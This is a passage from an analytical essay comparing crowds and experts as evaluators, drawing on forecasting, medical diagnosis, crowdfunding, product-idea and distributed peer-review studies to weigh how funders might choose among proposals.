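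DellaVigna and Pope looked for traits that identified the better experts. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and frequently cited researchers were less accurate than rarely cited ones. PhD students did at least as well as the professors. Experts who had published on the subject of a treatment forecast its results no better than those who had not, and experience of running studies with online workers did not help. The experts themselves predicted that the most cited among them would be more accurate.

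This is a difficulty for delegation, because the modelling results assume that evaluators judge candidates more accurately when the candidates are closer to their own field, and here a close match between the subject and an expert's publications made no difference. But all 15 treatments were about motivating people to press keys, so knowledge of one special topic may have added little to a general sense of how people behave. Specialist knowledge probably gives a crystallographer a larger advantage in judging crystallography proposals.

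DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers. The undergraduates made somewhat larger errors than the experts, the business students clearly larger ones, and the online workers much larger ones. But individuals in every group ranked the treatments about equally well, with a correlation of about 0.4 between their ranking and the true one. Averaging each group's forecasts before ranking the treatments raised the correlation to 0.83 for the experts, 0.71 for the business students and 0.95 for the online workers.

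The online workers had good relative judgment but poor absolute judgment. They greatly underestimated how often people would press the keys, and a quarter of them gave forecasts that were at least 200 points too low on average. A constant bias like this cancels out when an organisation compares candidates with one another.

A company that wants to know whether a bonus scheme will pay for itself needs to forecast the size of the scheme's effect, and should ask the experts. If it has already decided to run one of 15 schemes and wants the best, it only needs to rank them, and the online workers would do that at least as well. A study that measures only the size of forecast errors can therefore make experts look more valuable for choosing among candidates than they are.

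The gap between 0.95 and 0.83 is weak evidence that the online crowd ordered the treatments better than the experts did, because there were only 15 treatments. By the usual formula for rank correlation, moving one treatment eight places in an otherwise perfect list lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.87. The experts made one large mistake, on a treatment with very low pay, which could account for much of the gap. It is safer to conclude that the crowd did about as well as the experts.

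### Pooled diagnoses

In medicine, doctors with known specialties judge cases whose answers later become clear, so researchers can compare a group of generalists with the right specialist. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) did this with cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, where doctors and medical students solve structured cases online. Each participant independently listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers combined the lists into one weighted list. Combined lists from as few as two people were significantly more accurate than individual doctors' diagnoses, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine.

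Groups of non-specialists also did significantly better than individual specialists working on cases in their own specialty. This is strong evidence against giving every case to one well-matched expert, but it doesn't show that non-specialists are better than a group of specialists of the same size. The cases were written summaries, and a specialist may have a greater advantage when examining a patient or deciding which tests to order.

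Pooling doctors' judgments can beat the best doctor in the group. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined radiologists' independent readings of mammograms, using a majority vote and two rules based on a quorum, or minimum number of votes. All three rules caught more cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did, and the pooled decisions also beat the best radiologist. The review *Making better decisions in groups* describes similar results for majority votes on skin and breast cancer. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, extended the approach to general practitioners, whose patients have a much wider range of conditions.

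A group can also beat its best members in one respect and lose to them in another. *Enhancing mitosis quantification and detection in meningiomas with computational digital pathology* reports on pathologists who looked for dividing cells in images of brain tumours. Precision is the share of marked cells that were dividing, and sensitivity is the share of dividing cells that the pathologists marked.

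| Who decided | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Average pathologist | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| Groups of 3 | 0.897 | 0.699 |
| Groups of 37 | 0.966 | 0.724 |
| Best two individuals | 0.905 | 0.761 |

Pooling removed most of the false marks, but even groups of 37 missed dividing cells that the best two pathologists found. This is probably because a cell that only the sharpest observers notice gets too few votes. A funder that pooled judgments in the same way would finance few bad projects but overlook some good ones whose merits only the best evaluators could see. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much the funder loses by missing an exceptional project.

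Easy cases don't need as many evaluators as hard ones. If three doctors decide a yes/no question by majority and the first two agree, the third can't change the result. When each doctor is independently right 70% of the time, the first two agree in 58% of cases, so asking the third only when they disagree reduces the average number of readings from 3 to 2.42 without changing any decision.

Berger's *Efficient Crowds* describes three rules that use people's confidence in their own answers to decide when to stop adding evaluators to a case. *Making the wisdom of crowds efficient* reports that, in seven data sets on cancer diagnosis, forecasting, false news and criminology, the rules matched or exceeded the accuracy of widely used fixed-size crowds while using fewer people.

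Confidence may be less useful for choosing among candidates. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, confident non-experts made smaller errors, but confidence was essentially unrelated to how well people ordered the treatments. That may be because DellaVigna and Pope asked people how many of their forecasts would land within 100 points of the truth, not how good their order would be. A foundation that wants to stop early would do better to ask its readers how sure they are that a proposal belongs in the top ten.

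### When the thing to find is rare

Good projects may be rare, and people tend to miss rare things they are looking for. Airport screeners and radiologists say "no" more readily when most of what they see is harmless. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined whether pooling judgments corrects this tendency by having people classify images of white blood cells as cancerous or not.

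The first test used data from a laboratory experiment in which university students judged whether cells were cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew this, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes of three, five and seven students missed progressively more. This is the reversal in Condorcet's theorem, because the average student was wrong slightly more often than right on cancerous cells. When 25% of the cells were cancerous, larger crowds missed fewer of them.

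Larger crowds also raised fewer false alarms in the 10% condition. Because nine in ten cells were healthy, a crowd's overall accuracy could improve even as it found fewer of the unhealthy ones. A funder that judges reviewers by their share of correct decisions could overlook the same problem, because reviewers who reject nearly everything will be right most of the time if most proposals are bad.

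Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, an online platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The experiment mixed 750 unlabelled images, a fifth of which showed cancerous cells, with images that had known answers, and participants got feedback on the latter. When a fifth of the feedback images were cancerous and people answered yes or no, pooled answers from nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Making half of the feedback images cancerous reduced the misses but produced more false alarms. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers also reduced the misses.

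Their most effective remedy was to correct the crowd's probabilities. They used the images with known answers to estimate how far off people's probabilities were, then adjusted each person's answers. That alone made things worse, and the average of nine adjusted answers missed about 55% of the cancerous cells. A second correction, applied to the averages, cut the misses to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. After this correction, larger crowds missed fewer cancerous cells.

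The second correction raised the crowd's probabilities by a single formula, so it left the images in the same order. The crowd had therefore already ranked the images well, and its only error was being too reluctant to call them cancerous. Based on these figures, flagging the 150 images with the highest averages would have found about 90% of the 150 cancerous ones without the second correction. Choosing a fixed number from the top of a list can thus avoid this error, which is serious when people approve or reject each case separately. A foundation that funds ten proposals whatever their scores has this advantage, as long as its evaluators give scores and not just a yes or no.

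### Small groups that talk first

Whether we select better judges or pool more of them, the evaluators still work alone. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested whether discussion can remove errors that pooling can't. At a large public event, they asked 5,180 people eight questions about quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each answer. The audience then formed groups of five to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

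Averaging all the first answers reduced the error by 52% compared with individual answers. But the average of four group answers, from 20 people in total, had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 first answers.

Averaging 1,400 answers removes nearly all the noise, and most of the remaining error is shared. The discussions reduced this shared error, since the groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' first guesses. A single group's answer was still noisy, and the answer of one group, or the average of two, was no better than the average of five or ten separate guesses. Navajas and colleagues reduced both kinds of error by letting groups talk and then averaging their answers.

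A second chance to answer doesn't explain the result, because second answers reduced the crowd's error by less than 3% on the four questions nobody discussed. The groups' answers were also more accurate than the estimates from seven simple formulas for combining the members' first guesses, including the median and a rule that gave confident people more weight. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants reported mainly sharing arguments and reasoning together.

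Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so it was better to take people from different groups. The average of five people's second answers, given after discussion in five separate groups, was more accurate than the average of the entire audience's first answers.

A later study from the same researchers suggests that groups do better when they break a question into parts, according to the psychologist Tom Stafford's newsletter article *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*. To estimate the height of a tower, for example, they might estimate the number of storeys and the height of each. Groups told to do this made smaller errors than groups told to share their initial numbers, though the difference was fairly small (0.26 standard deviations). The comparison had only 30 groups on each side, which Stafford considers too few. The method helped less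 when people used it alone and their answers were then averaged.

These experiments measured estimates of well-known quantities, and the 49% figure comes from only four questions. Some of the shared error that discussion removed may have been the kind that cancels out anyway when choosing among candidates. Discussion can also correct only the errors that someone in the group can recognise, so it may not help if all five members are impressed by the same famous laboratory. The example from Becker and colleagues also showed that a discussion can improve a group's estimate and still push its vote the wrong way. The closest equivalent for the foundation would be to have several small panels discuss the proposals separately and report scores, then average those scores.

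### How much of a track record is needed

Members of a select crowd are chosen for their past accuracy, so the crowd's value depends on how well past accuracy predicts future accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues compared forecasters' rankings in consecutive seasons of the tournament. The correlation was 0.38 for polls and 0.20 for markets, where a single large bet can decide a trader's rank. A season had roughly 130 questions, so luck affects rankings a lot even over a long record.

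The correlation of 0.38 roughly indicates how much of a forecaster's lead over the average reflects skill. If skill stays constant and luck is independent from one question to the next, skill accounts for about n/(n + 212) of the lead after n questions.

| Past questions | Share of a forecaster's lead that is skill |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 19% |
| 130 | 38% |
| 260 | 55% |
| 520 | 71% |

The real shares are probably somewhat higher, because the comparison left out forecasters who had reached elite status. The shares could also be very different in other fields. Still, at this rate, a reviewer who learns the outcomes of ten funded projects a year would need about 21 years to reach 50%.

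Choosing a select crowd requires less certainty about who is most skilled than choosing the single best judge. Suppose an organisation has 100 forecasters and one season of results. By the formula for picking from a pool, the top-ranked forecaster will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations more skilled than the mean, and the top five about 1.2. Taking five instead of one gives up little skill, and averaging their judgments removes much of their noise. After only 20 questions, the figures fall to 0.7 and 0.6. The selected judges are then not much better than the rest, so there is less reason to leave anybody out.

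Once an organisation has long enough records of its judges' accuracy, it can keep all the judges and give the better ones more weight. Huang, Broomell and Golman note in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd* that this requires the judges' accuracy to be known and stable, whereas a plain average of the best-performing group's judgments has worked well in practice.

In some tasks, a single test question can help identify accurate forecasters. DellaVigna and Pope found that non-experts who were 100 points more accurate on one treatment were about 30 points more accurate on the others, while for experts the figure was 9 points. Using this test with measures of effort and confidence, they could pick out the top fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, whose individual forecasts were 15% more accurate than the experts'. But someone who expects too little effort in one treatment will expect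 too little in all of them, so the test partly detects a general bias that doesn't affect how they rank the treatments. The test also predicted how well people ranked the treatments, but less strongly.

An organisation without known answers can measure how often each evaluator agrees with the others. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites research showing that this can be a good substitute for a track record, because accurate people tend to agree on the correct answer. The method works only if individuals are right more often than chance. On the rare cancerous cells that most of the students missed, the students who agreed most with their classmates would have missed the most.

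## Contests on real projects: ventures, product ideas and theatre

Unlike quiz questions and medical images, a new venture has no right answer when it is judged, and the judges often change its prospects by funding it or turning it down. Researchers have still had crowds and experts judge the same real projects. Some then waited to see how the projects turned out, while others measured only how far the two groups agreed.

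### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

On the crowdfunding website Kickstarter, people ask the public to fund their projects over several weeks. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people to predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most. The campaigns were still open at the time, in the autumn of 2025, so nobody could look up the results. The judges read anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the money raised so far and the comments from backers.

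The crowd was 346 managers from an online research platform. Each manager predicted which project would raise more in each of three pairs, and the researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons they won. The experts were three students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme with professional experience in investment or related fields. Each expert ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without outside help.

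| Who judged | Rank correlation with funds raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the best possible top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd of managers | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column divides the money raised by a judge's top five projects by the money raised by the five most successful ones. The best investor ordered the whole list better than the crowd did, but the crowd chose a much better top five than any of the investors. (Several AI models ordered the list better than all of them.)

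Both results are possible because two projects raised most of the money. A control ring for heavy keyboard users raised $481,926 and a modular vacuum cleaner raised $428,684, together 78% of the total raised by the best possible top five. The crowd's top five included both projects, while the best investor's included only one.

A judge who put these two projects first and ranked the other 28 at random would, on average, have a rank correlation of 0.19, order 57% of the pairs correctly and capture 82% of the best possible value, almost the same as the crowd. A rank correlation counts putting two failed apps in the wrong order as heavily as a mistake about the vacuum cleaner, so it can be close to zero for a judge who finds the winners. Csaszar and colleagues give the same explanation, and report that the crowd stayed ahead of the best investor for portfolios of up to 12 projects.

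But this also means most of the crowd's lead depends on where one project was ranked. If the best investor had moved the missing winner into the top five, the investor's share would have risen from 50% to at least 78%. The crowd's success was probably not pure luck, since a random top five would include both winners only about once in 43 attempts. However, this is a single result from one set of 30 projects.

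A crude rule that ranked every physical product above all the software would have ordered the pairs about as well as the best investor. Thirteen of the projects were physical products. The other 17 were apps, websites and other software, and none of those raised more than $15,600. With a random order within each group, the rule would on average have put 69% of pairs in the right order. It would have captured only about 42% of the best possible value, because it treats the vacuum cleaner the same as a bottle opener. The rule is also easy to find in hindsight and might fail on the next 30 projects.

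Although the crowd had 346 managers, each saw only six projects, so a project's position depended on about 69 comparisons. The researchers wanted a judgment on every pair in both orders, which takes 870 comparisons. The managers supplied about 1,040, so most ordered pairs had a single judge. Producing the crowd's ranking still took over 2,000 project readings, compared with 30 for an investor.

With only 30 projects, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the crowd's 0.19 can't be distinguished from guessing. Three investors are also too few to show how well investors do in general. An organisation hiring one of them would not have known in advance whether it was getting the investor with a correlation of 0.45 or the one with 0.04.

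Measuring success by money raised on Kickstarter probably favoured the crowd. Kickstarter backers are a crowd too, so the managers were predicting what a larger group of non-experts would like. The money raised doesn't show whether the ring worked, whether its makers delivered it, or whether their company survived. An investor who marked the ring down because it looked hard to manufacture would have lost accuracy in this test, but might have been right about the business.

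### Plays that only the crowd would fund

Mollick and Nanda (2016), in *Wisdom or Madness?*, chose theatre because the public and the experts seem likely to want different things in the arts. They asked a panel of national experts to judge 120 theatre projects from Kickstarter and compared the experts' decisions with those of the backers. The two groups agreed to a significant degree. When they disagreed, it was far more often because the crowd was willing to fund a project that the experts might have turned down.

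That imbalance shows only that the crowd approved more projects than the experts did, not that its taste was more adventurous or worse. If both groups had chosen the same number, say 50 out of 120, the number of projects chosen only by the crowd would equal the number chosen only by the experts. A crowd that ranked the plays exactly as the experts did, but had a lower standard for approval, would produce the same imbalance.

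Mollick and Nanda found no quantitative or qualitative differences in outcomes between the projects that only the crowd had funded and those that both groups had chosen. If the crowd had merely been too lenient, its extra projects should have done worse. They conclude that crowdfunding can reduce false negatives, meaning good projects that the evaluators reject.

The finding has a statistical weakness, since 120 projects leave few in each group. If each group had 30 projects and the true success rates were 80% and 60%, a standard test would fail to detect the difference more often than not. Outcomes are also missing for most of the plays that the experts liked and the crowd didn't fund, so nobody knows how many good plays the crowd missed.

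Mollick and Nanda suggest giving projects more than one place to apply, rather than averaging the public's opinion with the panel's, as the usual argument for pooling would. Suppose a panel and a crowd each miss 40% of good projects and accept 20% of bad ones, and make their errors independently. If every project applies to both, only 16% of the good ones will be missed, but 36% of the bad ones will get money from at least one. This is a good trade-off when the projects are small plays and the backers are spending their own money. A foundation that can afford only ten grants has less freedom to accept extra projects, because each one has to replace another.

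### Consumers as evaluators

Quirky was a company that turned ideas from its online community into household products, most of them simple and cheap. In *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation* (2014), Kornish and Ulrich tested whose ratings of the original idea descriptions best predicted the sales of products in Quirky's store.

*Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (Bettencourt, 2017) describes a test of 160 products. Consumers rated how likely they would be to buy each product on a five-point scale, without knowing its price. Experts in marketing and product development used a ten-point scale to estimate how many units each would sell. Neither group knew Quirky's products beforehand.

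The consumers' ratings predicted sales better than the experts' ratings did. The experts' ratings predicted sales to some extent, but they poorly predicted the number of units sold, which the experts had been asked to judge. Kornish and Ulrich found that as few as 20 consumers gave reliable predictions, and that an idea one standard deviation better sold at a rate about 50% higher. The best-rated of ten ideas in a new pool would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and if the same relationship held, it would sell nearly 90% more than an average idea.

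The consumers had an easier question than the experts, because they only had to say what they wanted themselves, not guess what other people would want. A panel of consumers is therefore a small sample of the market. Suppose 30% of buyers would want one product and 20% another. The more popular product comes out ahead about 77% of the time in a random panel of 20 buyers (counting ties as half), and about 95% of the time in a panel of 100. Shared error doesn't limit how accurate a larger panel can be, as long as the panel resembles the buyers and its members would buy what they say they want.

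Consumers don't always buy what they say they will. Kornish and Ulrich found that the quality of the raw idea predicted consumers' intention to buy the finished design better than that intention predicted how the product did in the market. Asking more consumers would not close the gap between stated intentions and purchases.

Quirky had also done most of the selecting before the 160 products went on sale. Bettencourt writes that its members submitted more than 100 ideas a week and that it developed only the best. The experts may have been better than consumers at recognising the hopeless ideas, but sales figures can't show this because those ideas never reached the store.

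For the foundation, the composition of the consumer panel matters more than its size. Twenty people who might buy a kitchen gadget have information about its likely sales that an expert lacks. Fifty scientists with general backgrounds have no such advantage over a protein chemist in judging a new method in protein chemistry, because they won't be the ones using it.

### Feasibility, demand and novelty

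The case for using experts is strongest when a project could fail for technical reasons. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2020), in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, studied how 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives judged 537 ventures from short written summaries, without meeting the founders. The founders never saw the evaluations, so a good rating couldn't help a venture by encouraging its team. An earlier version, *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, tests whether early assessments predict which ideas people later bring to market.

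Scott and colleagues found that the experts could tell better ventures from worse ones, even after allowing for the characteristics stated outright in the summaries, but could do so effectively only in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. A medical device can fail because the physics is wrong or the trials will take ten years, and someone who has built one may notice such problems from a summary. A travel app will probably work, but it is harder to predict whether anyone will use it.

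No crowd judged these 537 ventures, so the comparison with consumers at Quirky is indirect, and a crowd might also have done well on the medical devices. Still, the two studies are consistent, since experts were useful where technical knowledge matters most and consumers were useful where demand does. Denker, in *The Crucial Role of Domain Knowledge in Evaluating Early-Stage New Product Ideas*, concludes that a good evaluator needs both kinds of knowledge, and that people outside the company can have both, particularly "lead users", whose needs are ahead of most of the market. A company could therefore recruit some evaluators from its most demanding customers.

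It is harder to tell whether crowds or experts are better at judging novelty. Experts know what already exists, so they can recognise a repackaged old idea that an amateur may take for a breakthrough. But experts who have spent years doing things one way may be slow to see the value of another.

Wimbauer, Figge and Haeussler (2019), in *Distant Search, but Local Implementation?*, studied 869 ideas that the public submitted to two contests run by a German carmaker in 2010. On the contest website, 377 participants voted with a like/dislike button. Ten company experts rated every idea for creativity, market potential and fit with the company, and gave an overall score. Eight years later, the company's innovation staff found that 186 of the ideas matched products or development projects that it had started since the contests.

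| Whose favourite the idea was in 2010 | Ideas | Share the company later implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups' | 89 | 58% |
| The company experts' only | 151 | 40% |
| The crowd's only | 197 | 29% |
| Neither group's | 432 | 4% |

Overall, the company implemented 47% of its experts' favourites and 38% of the crowd's. This measure favours the experts, because the company decided what to implement using much the same standards as they did. It also doesn't show whether any of the ideas made money. In most cases only one member of staff judged whether an idea matched a later project, and a match doesn't mean the project came from the contest.

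The two lists were more useful together than either was alone. The experts' favourites included 112 of the 186 ideas that the company later implemented. Adding the crowd's favourites raises this to 169, but requires reading 437 ideas closely instead of 240. The half of the pool that neither group liked contained only 17 of the implemented ideas.

The crowd liked some kinds of novel idea more than the company did. If an idea would change how the main parts of a car work together, its odds of being a favourite of the crowd alone, rather than the company alone, were about three times as high, although this estimate is imprecise. The crowd also favoured ideas outside the company's strategic priorities. The two groups didn't differ significantly on ideas that were merely unlike the other submissions.

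Wimbauer and colleagues call the 57 implemented ideas that only the crowd had favoured "hidden treasures". Compared with the other implemented ideas, these tended to have low expert scores for market potential and company fit and high scores for creativity. Across the whole pool, good scores on all three criteria made implementation more likely, so the criteria were useful on average even though they led experts to miss some good ideas. The experts may also have been right about some of the hidden treasures in 2010, because an idea that is impractical one year can be sensible eight years later.

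The choice of evaluators can also affect how novel the submissions are. In *Organizational vs. Crowd Selection*, Deniz and Sørensen (2019) ran two online contests and varied what participants knew about the judges. People who expected a crowd to judge their ideas submitted a wider variety of ideas. Deniz and Sørensen argue that people cater to a judge's taste when they can guess it, and that a crowd's taste is harder to guess. A foundation that announces a public vote may therefore receive a broader pool of submissions than one that names its three specialists, and a broader pool is harder for three specialists to cover.

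### When the experts' choice is the standard

Studies of idea screening often measure only whether a crowd agrees with the people who normally decide. At Coloplast, which makes disposable medical equipment, 93 employees produced 99 product ideas in a series of workshops. Seven senior marketers then spent a day together choosing 12 of these for development. Onarheim and Christensen (2011), in *Idea Screening in Engineering Design Using Employee-Driven Wisdom of the Crowds*, had 35 of the employees vote yes or no on each idea, separately and online.

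Five of the employees' 12 most popular ideas were also among the marketers' 12, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The correlation between the employees' votes and the marketers' choices was 0.32, which is low partly because the marketers' choices were yes or no. If the votes roughly followed a bell curve, the correlation would have been only about 0.6 even if the employees' top 12 had matched the marketers' exactly.

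Pooling the votes removed one of the two biases the experiment compared, employees' favouritism towards their own ideas. On average, they approved 81% of the ideas they had worked on and 40% of the others. Yet when Onarheim and Christensen discarded everyone's votes on their own ideas, the correlation with the marketers was still 0.32 and the two lists still had five ideas in common. Each employee had worked on only about six ideas, and different employees favoured different ones, so the favouritism averaged out. It would have been a serious problem if ten colleagues had developed the same idea and all voted for it.

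Less experienced employees also tended to choose ideas with more drawings. Everyone saw the same drawings, so this error was shared. Kornish and Jones (2021) report in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End* that longer descriptions similarly made ideas seem more creative. At Coloplast, a professional designer had redrawn all the sketches in one style, which probably kept the effect of drawings small. A funder could similarly give every applicant the same form and word limit.

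Onarheim and Christensen recommend relying more on experienced employees, who shared seven choices with the marketers, compared with five for inexperienced employees. But because of ties, the experienced group's list had 16 ideas and the other group's had 14, and their correlations with the marketers were nearly the same (0.33 and 0.29). The evidence that experience helped is therefore weak. It also concerns only agreement with the marketers, so Onarheim and Christensen suggest using the employees' votes as a supplement.

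In *Exploring Users' Appropriateness as a Proxy for Experts*, Magnusson, Wästlund and Netz (2016) ask whether a company could use its customers instead of professional experts to screen product and service ideas in the first round. Wimbauer and colleagues describe the agreement between customers and experts as considerable. But this agreement would be of little help to a company that suspects its experts of preferring familiar ideas, because customers who made the same choices would favor familiar ideas too.

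### Herding and popularity

The managers, consumers and Coloplast employees judged alone, but visitors to an open platform such as Kickstarter can see how much a project has already raised. A large total makes the project look promising. If backers copy one another, thousands of them may provide only a few independent opinions.

A simple model shows how much this can reduce accuracy. Suppose people vote one after another on which of two projects is better, and each person's private opinion is right 60% of the time. They follow that opinion until one project leads by two votes. From then on everyone backs the leader, because a lead of two outweighs one private opinion. The better project wins only 69% of the time, however many people vote. If 101 people had voted independently, it would have won 98% of the time.

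Real backers don't all copy so readily, and some early backers may know a lot about the product, which would make following them sensible. But herding affects the evidence as well as backers' decisions, because the $481,926 for the control ring came from people who could watch the total rise. Part of the gap between the ring and an ordinary project may therefore come from an early lead rather than a better product, and no judge reading a summary could have predicted that part.

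Exposure can distort votes even if voters don't copy each other. In the carmaker's contests, some ideas were online for over three months and others for less than a day. Wimbauer and colleagues estimated that an extra 30 days online multiplied an idea's odds of being the crowd's favourite rather than the company's by about eight, with other measured features held equal. They corrected for this in their analysis, but a company that only counted likes would have rewarded people for submitting early.

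Wimbauer and colleagues found that the crowd preferred less formal wording, but that ideas with pictures were no more likely to be favourites of the crowd alone than of the company alone. Earlier research they cite had found that crowds favoured ideas with pictures and simple language.

Another objection is that crowds favour what is popular, which would be true even if their members judged independently. A vote measures what people want now, but some funders exist to pay for things that people don't yet know they want, or that will never have a large audience. The theatre results weaken this objection a little, since the plays that only the crowd funded turned out no worse, but the plays most in need of a patron are those the crowd leaves unfunded. Sales and money raised are the wrong measures of success for such projects, so a crowd that predicts them well may still choose poorly.

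Herding is easier to prevent. An organisation can hide the votes until the end, show the candidates in a random order and give each one the same number of readers. The Coloplast survey randomised the order for each employee and had them all judge all 99 ideas. This takes more effort than counting likes on a website, and it loses volunteers who would only look at ideas that interest them.

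## Peer review: many applicants against appointed panels

Funders, observatories and conferences usually appoint a small panel to judge submissions. Some now use distributed peer review, in which the applicants in a funding or observing round review one another's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. These applicants are a crowd, since there are hundreds of them and most don't specialise in the topic of the proposal they are reviewing. But they are also researchers, often from a neighbouring field, so comparing them with a panel means comparing many experts with a few senior ones.

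### How applicants judge one another

The largest system of this kind is at ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile where astronomers request over seven times as much observing time as is available. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) describe it in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*. The lead scientist on each proposal names a team member, who may be a graduate student, as a reviewer. An algorithm then sends each reviewer ten proposals close to their expertise, so that every proposal gets ten reviews. The algorithm originally matched keywords, but since 2023 it has inferred expertise from the proposals reviewers have submitted.

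Reviewers work alone, ranking their ten proposals from best to worst and writing comments. They can then read the other reviewers' anonymous comments and revise their rankings, but they change only 6.5% of the ranks. ALMA combines each proposal's ten ranks to produce an overall ranking. If a reviewer doesn't finish, ALMA automatically rejects that reviewer's own proposal.

The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, tried a different version in 2024. Co-applicants reviewed too, and each person graded four or five proposals on a nine-point scale. An algorithm assigned the reviewers, avoiding those from the applicants' own institutions and favouring those from the same discipline. For each proposal, the foundation dropped the highest and lowest grades and averaged the rest.

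Applicants have a reason to mark their rivals down. Forced ranking limits the damage because a reviewer who puts a strong rival last has to move other rivals up. One reviewer can also shift the average of ten ranks by at most 0.9 places. Dropping the extreme grades removes a single hostile score, but not a second one. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) describes a stronger safeguard, in which the proposals are split into two pools and applicants review only the pool they aren't competing in. This works best when the proposals are similar, but the Volkswagen Foundation's were too varied for it.

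Cheating also gains an applicant little in a large round. With ten winners among 140 proposals, an applicant who reads four rival proposals has only about a 26% chance of seeing any eventual winner. Removing that winner would help only the next proposal in line. The incentive to cheat is much stronger in a small round, where each applicant reads a large share of the competition.

*Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation's bonus points for good reviewing raised concerns about a bias towards consensus. Reviewers who expect a reward for agreeing with others may report what they think the others will say, which removes the independence that makes a crowd useful.

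### From 150 panellists to 1,000 applicants

ALMA used panels from 2011 to 2019 and moved to distributed peer review in 2021. Carpenter and Corvillón compared the two systems using over 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. Under the old system, about 150 panellists a cycle read roughly 100 proposals each, scored them alone, and then met to discuss and rescore all but the weakest. Under the new system, about 1,000 applicants a cycle review the proposals instead.

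Carpenter and Corvillón compared how much reviewers disagreed by measuring the spread of the ranks each proposal received. Panellists had given scores rather than ranks, so the researchers used those scores to simulate how the panellists would have ranked sets of ten proposals.

| Who ranked the proposals | Typical spread of ranks | Proposals ranked both first and last |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2.63 | 26% |
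| Panellists before discussion (simulated) | 2.59 | – |
| Panellists after discussion (simulated) | 2.40 | 17% |

Random ranking would give a spread of about 2.9, and about 41% of proposals would be ranked first by one reviewer and last by another. Even if reviewers agreed perfectly, the spread for a typical proposal would be about 1.3, because each reviewer compares it with a different set of nine others. Applicants and panellists working alone were therefore about equally close to random.

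The effect of discussion looks larger than it does in the table when agreement is measured by how often two evaluators put a pair of proposals in the same order. Before discussion, panellists did so about 56% or 57% of the time, as did applicants, when chance would give 50%. After discussion, panellists agreed on 63% to 71% of pairs, so their agreement beyond chance at least doubled.

Reviewers may agree more after a meeting because someone spotted a flaw and convinced the others, or because they gave way to a confident colleague, and we can't tell which from the rankings. In the crowd experiment by Navajas and colleagues, discussion in small groups reduced shared error, but that task had known answers. Carpenter and Corvillón also cite studies in which the members of each panel agreed with one another, but separate panels reached substantially different decisions on the same proposals.

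The two systems favoured similar kinds of proposal. About 87% of the scientific keywords applicants used appeared among the top 15% of proposals under both, and most differences by region, gender and type of observation stayed the same. The most experienced applicants lost much of their advantage, but this probably had little to do with who was reviewing. ALMA began hiding applicants' identities from reviewers when it adopted distributed peer review. The experienced applicants' advantage had started to shrink two years earlier, when ALMA still used panels but stopped showing who led each proposal.

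Because of this overlap, the study can't isolate the effect of replacing panels. It also can't show whether applicants and panels would choose the same proposals, because they judged different ones in different years. Applicants and panels could give galaxy research the same share of telescope time but choose different galaxy proposals.

An earlier, smaller experiment at the European Southern Observatory had a similar result. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) reports that distributed review was statistically the same as a traditional panel.

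### The same 140 proposals under both systems

The Volkswagen Foundation had both its applicants and a panel judge the same 140 proposals for interdisciplinary research in the humanities and social sciences. It funded each group's choices. Butters and colleagues analysed the results.

| | Applicants | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| People | 323, two of them excused | 8 panellists, plus staff |
| Proposals that reviewers read | 140 | 70, after staff rejected half |
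| Reviews | 1,387 | 140 |
| Average time per review | 76 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Total time, including meetings | 1,763 hours | 279 hours |
| Duration | about 6 weeks | about 13 to 14 weeks |
| Proposals recommended | 10 | 11 |

Only three proposals were on both lists. If both groups had chosen at random, they would have shared 0.8 proposals on average, and three or more about 3% of the time. The applicants agreed more with the staff and the panel about which proposals deserved a closer look. Nine of the applicants' ten choices had survived the staff's first cut, and eight reached the panel's discussion, compared with five and three expected by chance. But the panel's choices came from the full range of the applicants' ranking.

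The disagreement between the two groups does not show that either judged badly, because the applicants would also have chosen many different winners if they had repeated their own review. Butters and colleagues simulated repeat rounds by drawing at random from the reviews each proposal had received. On average, 5.49 of the ten winners won again. No proposal won in every simulated round, and 74% of all proposals won in at least one.

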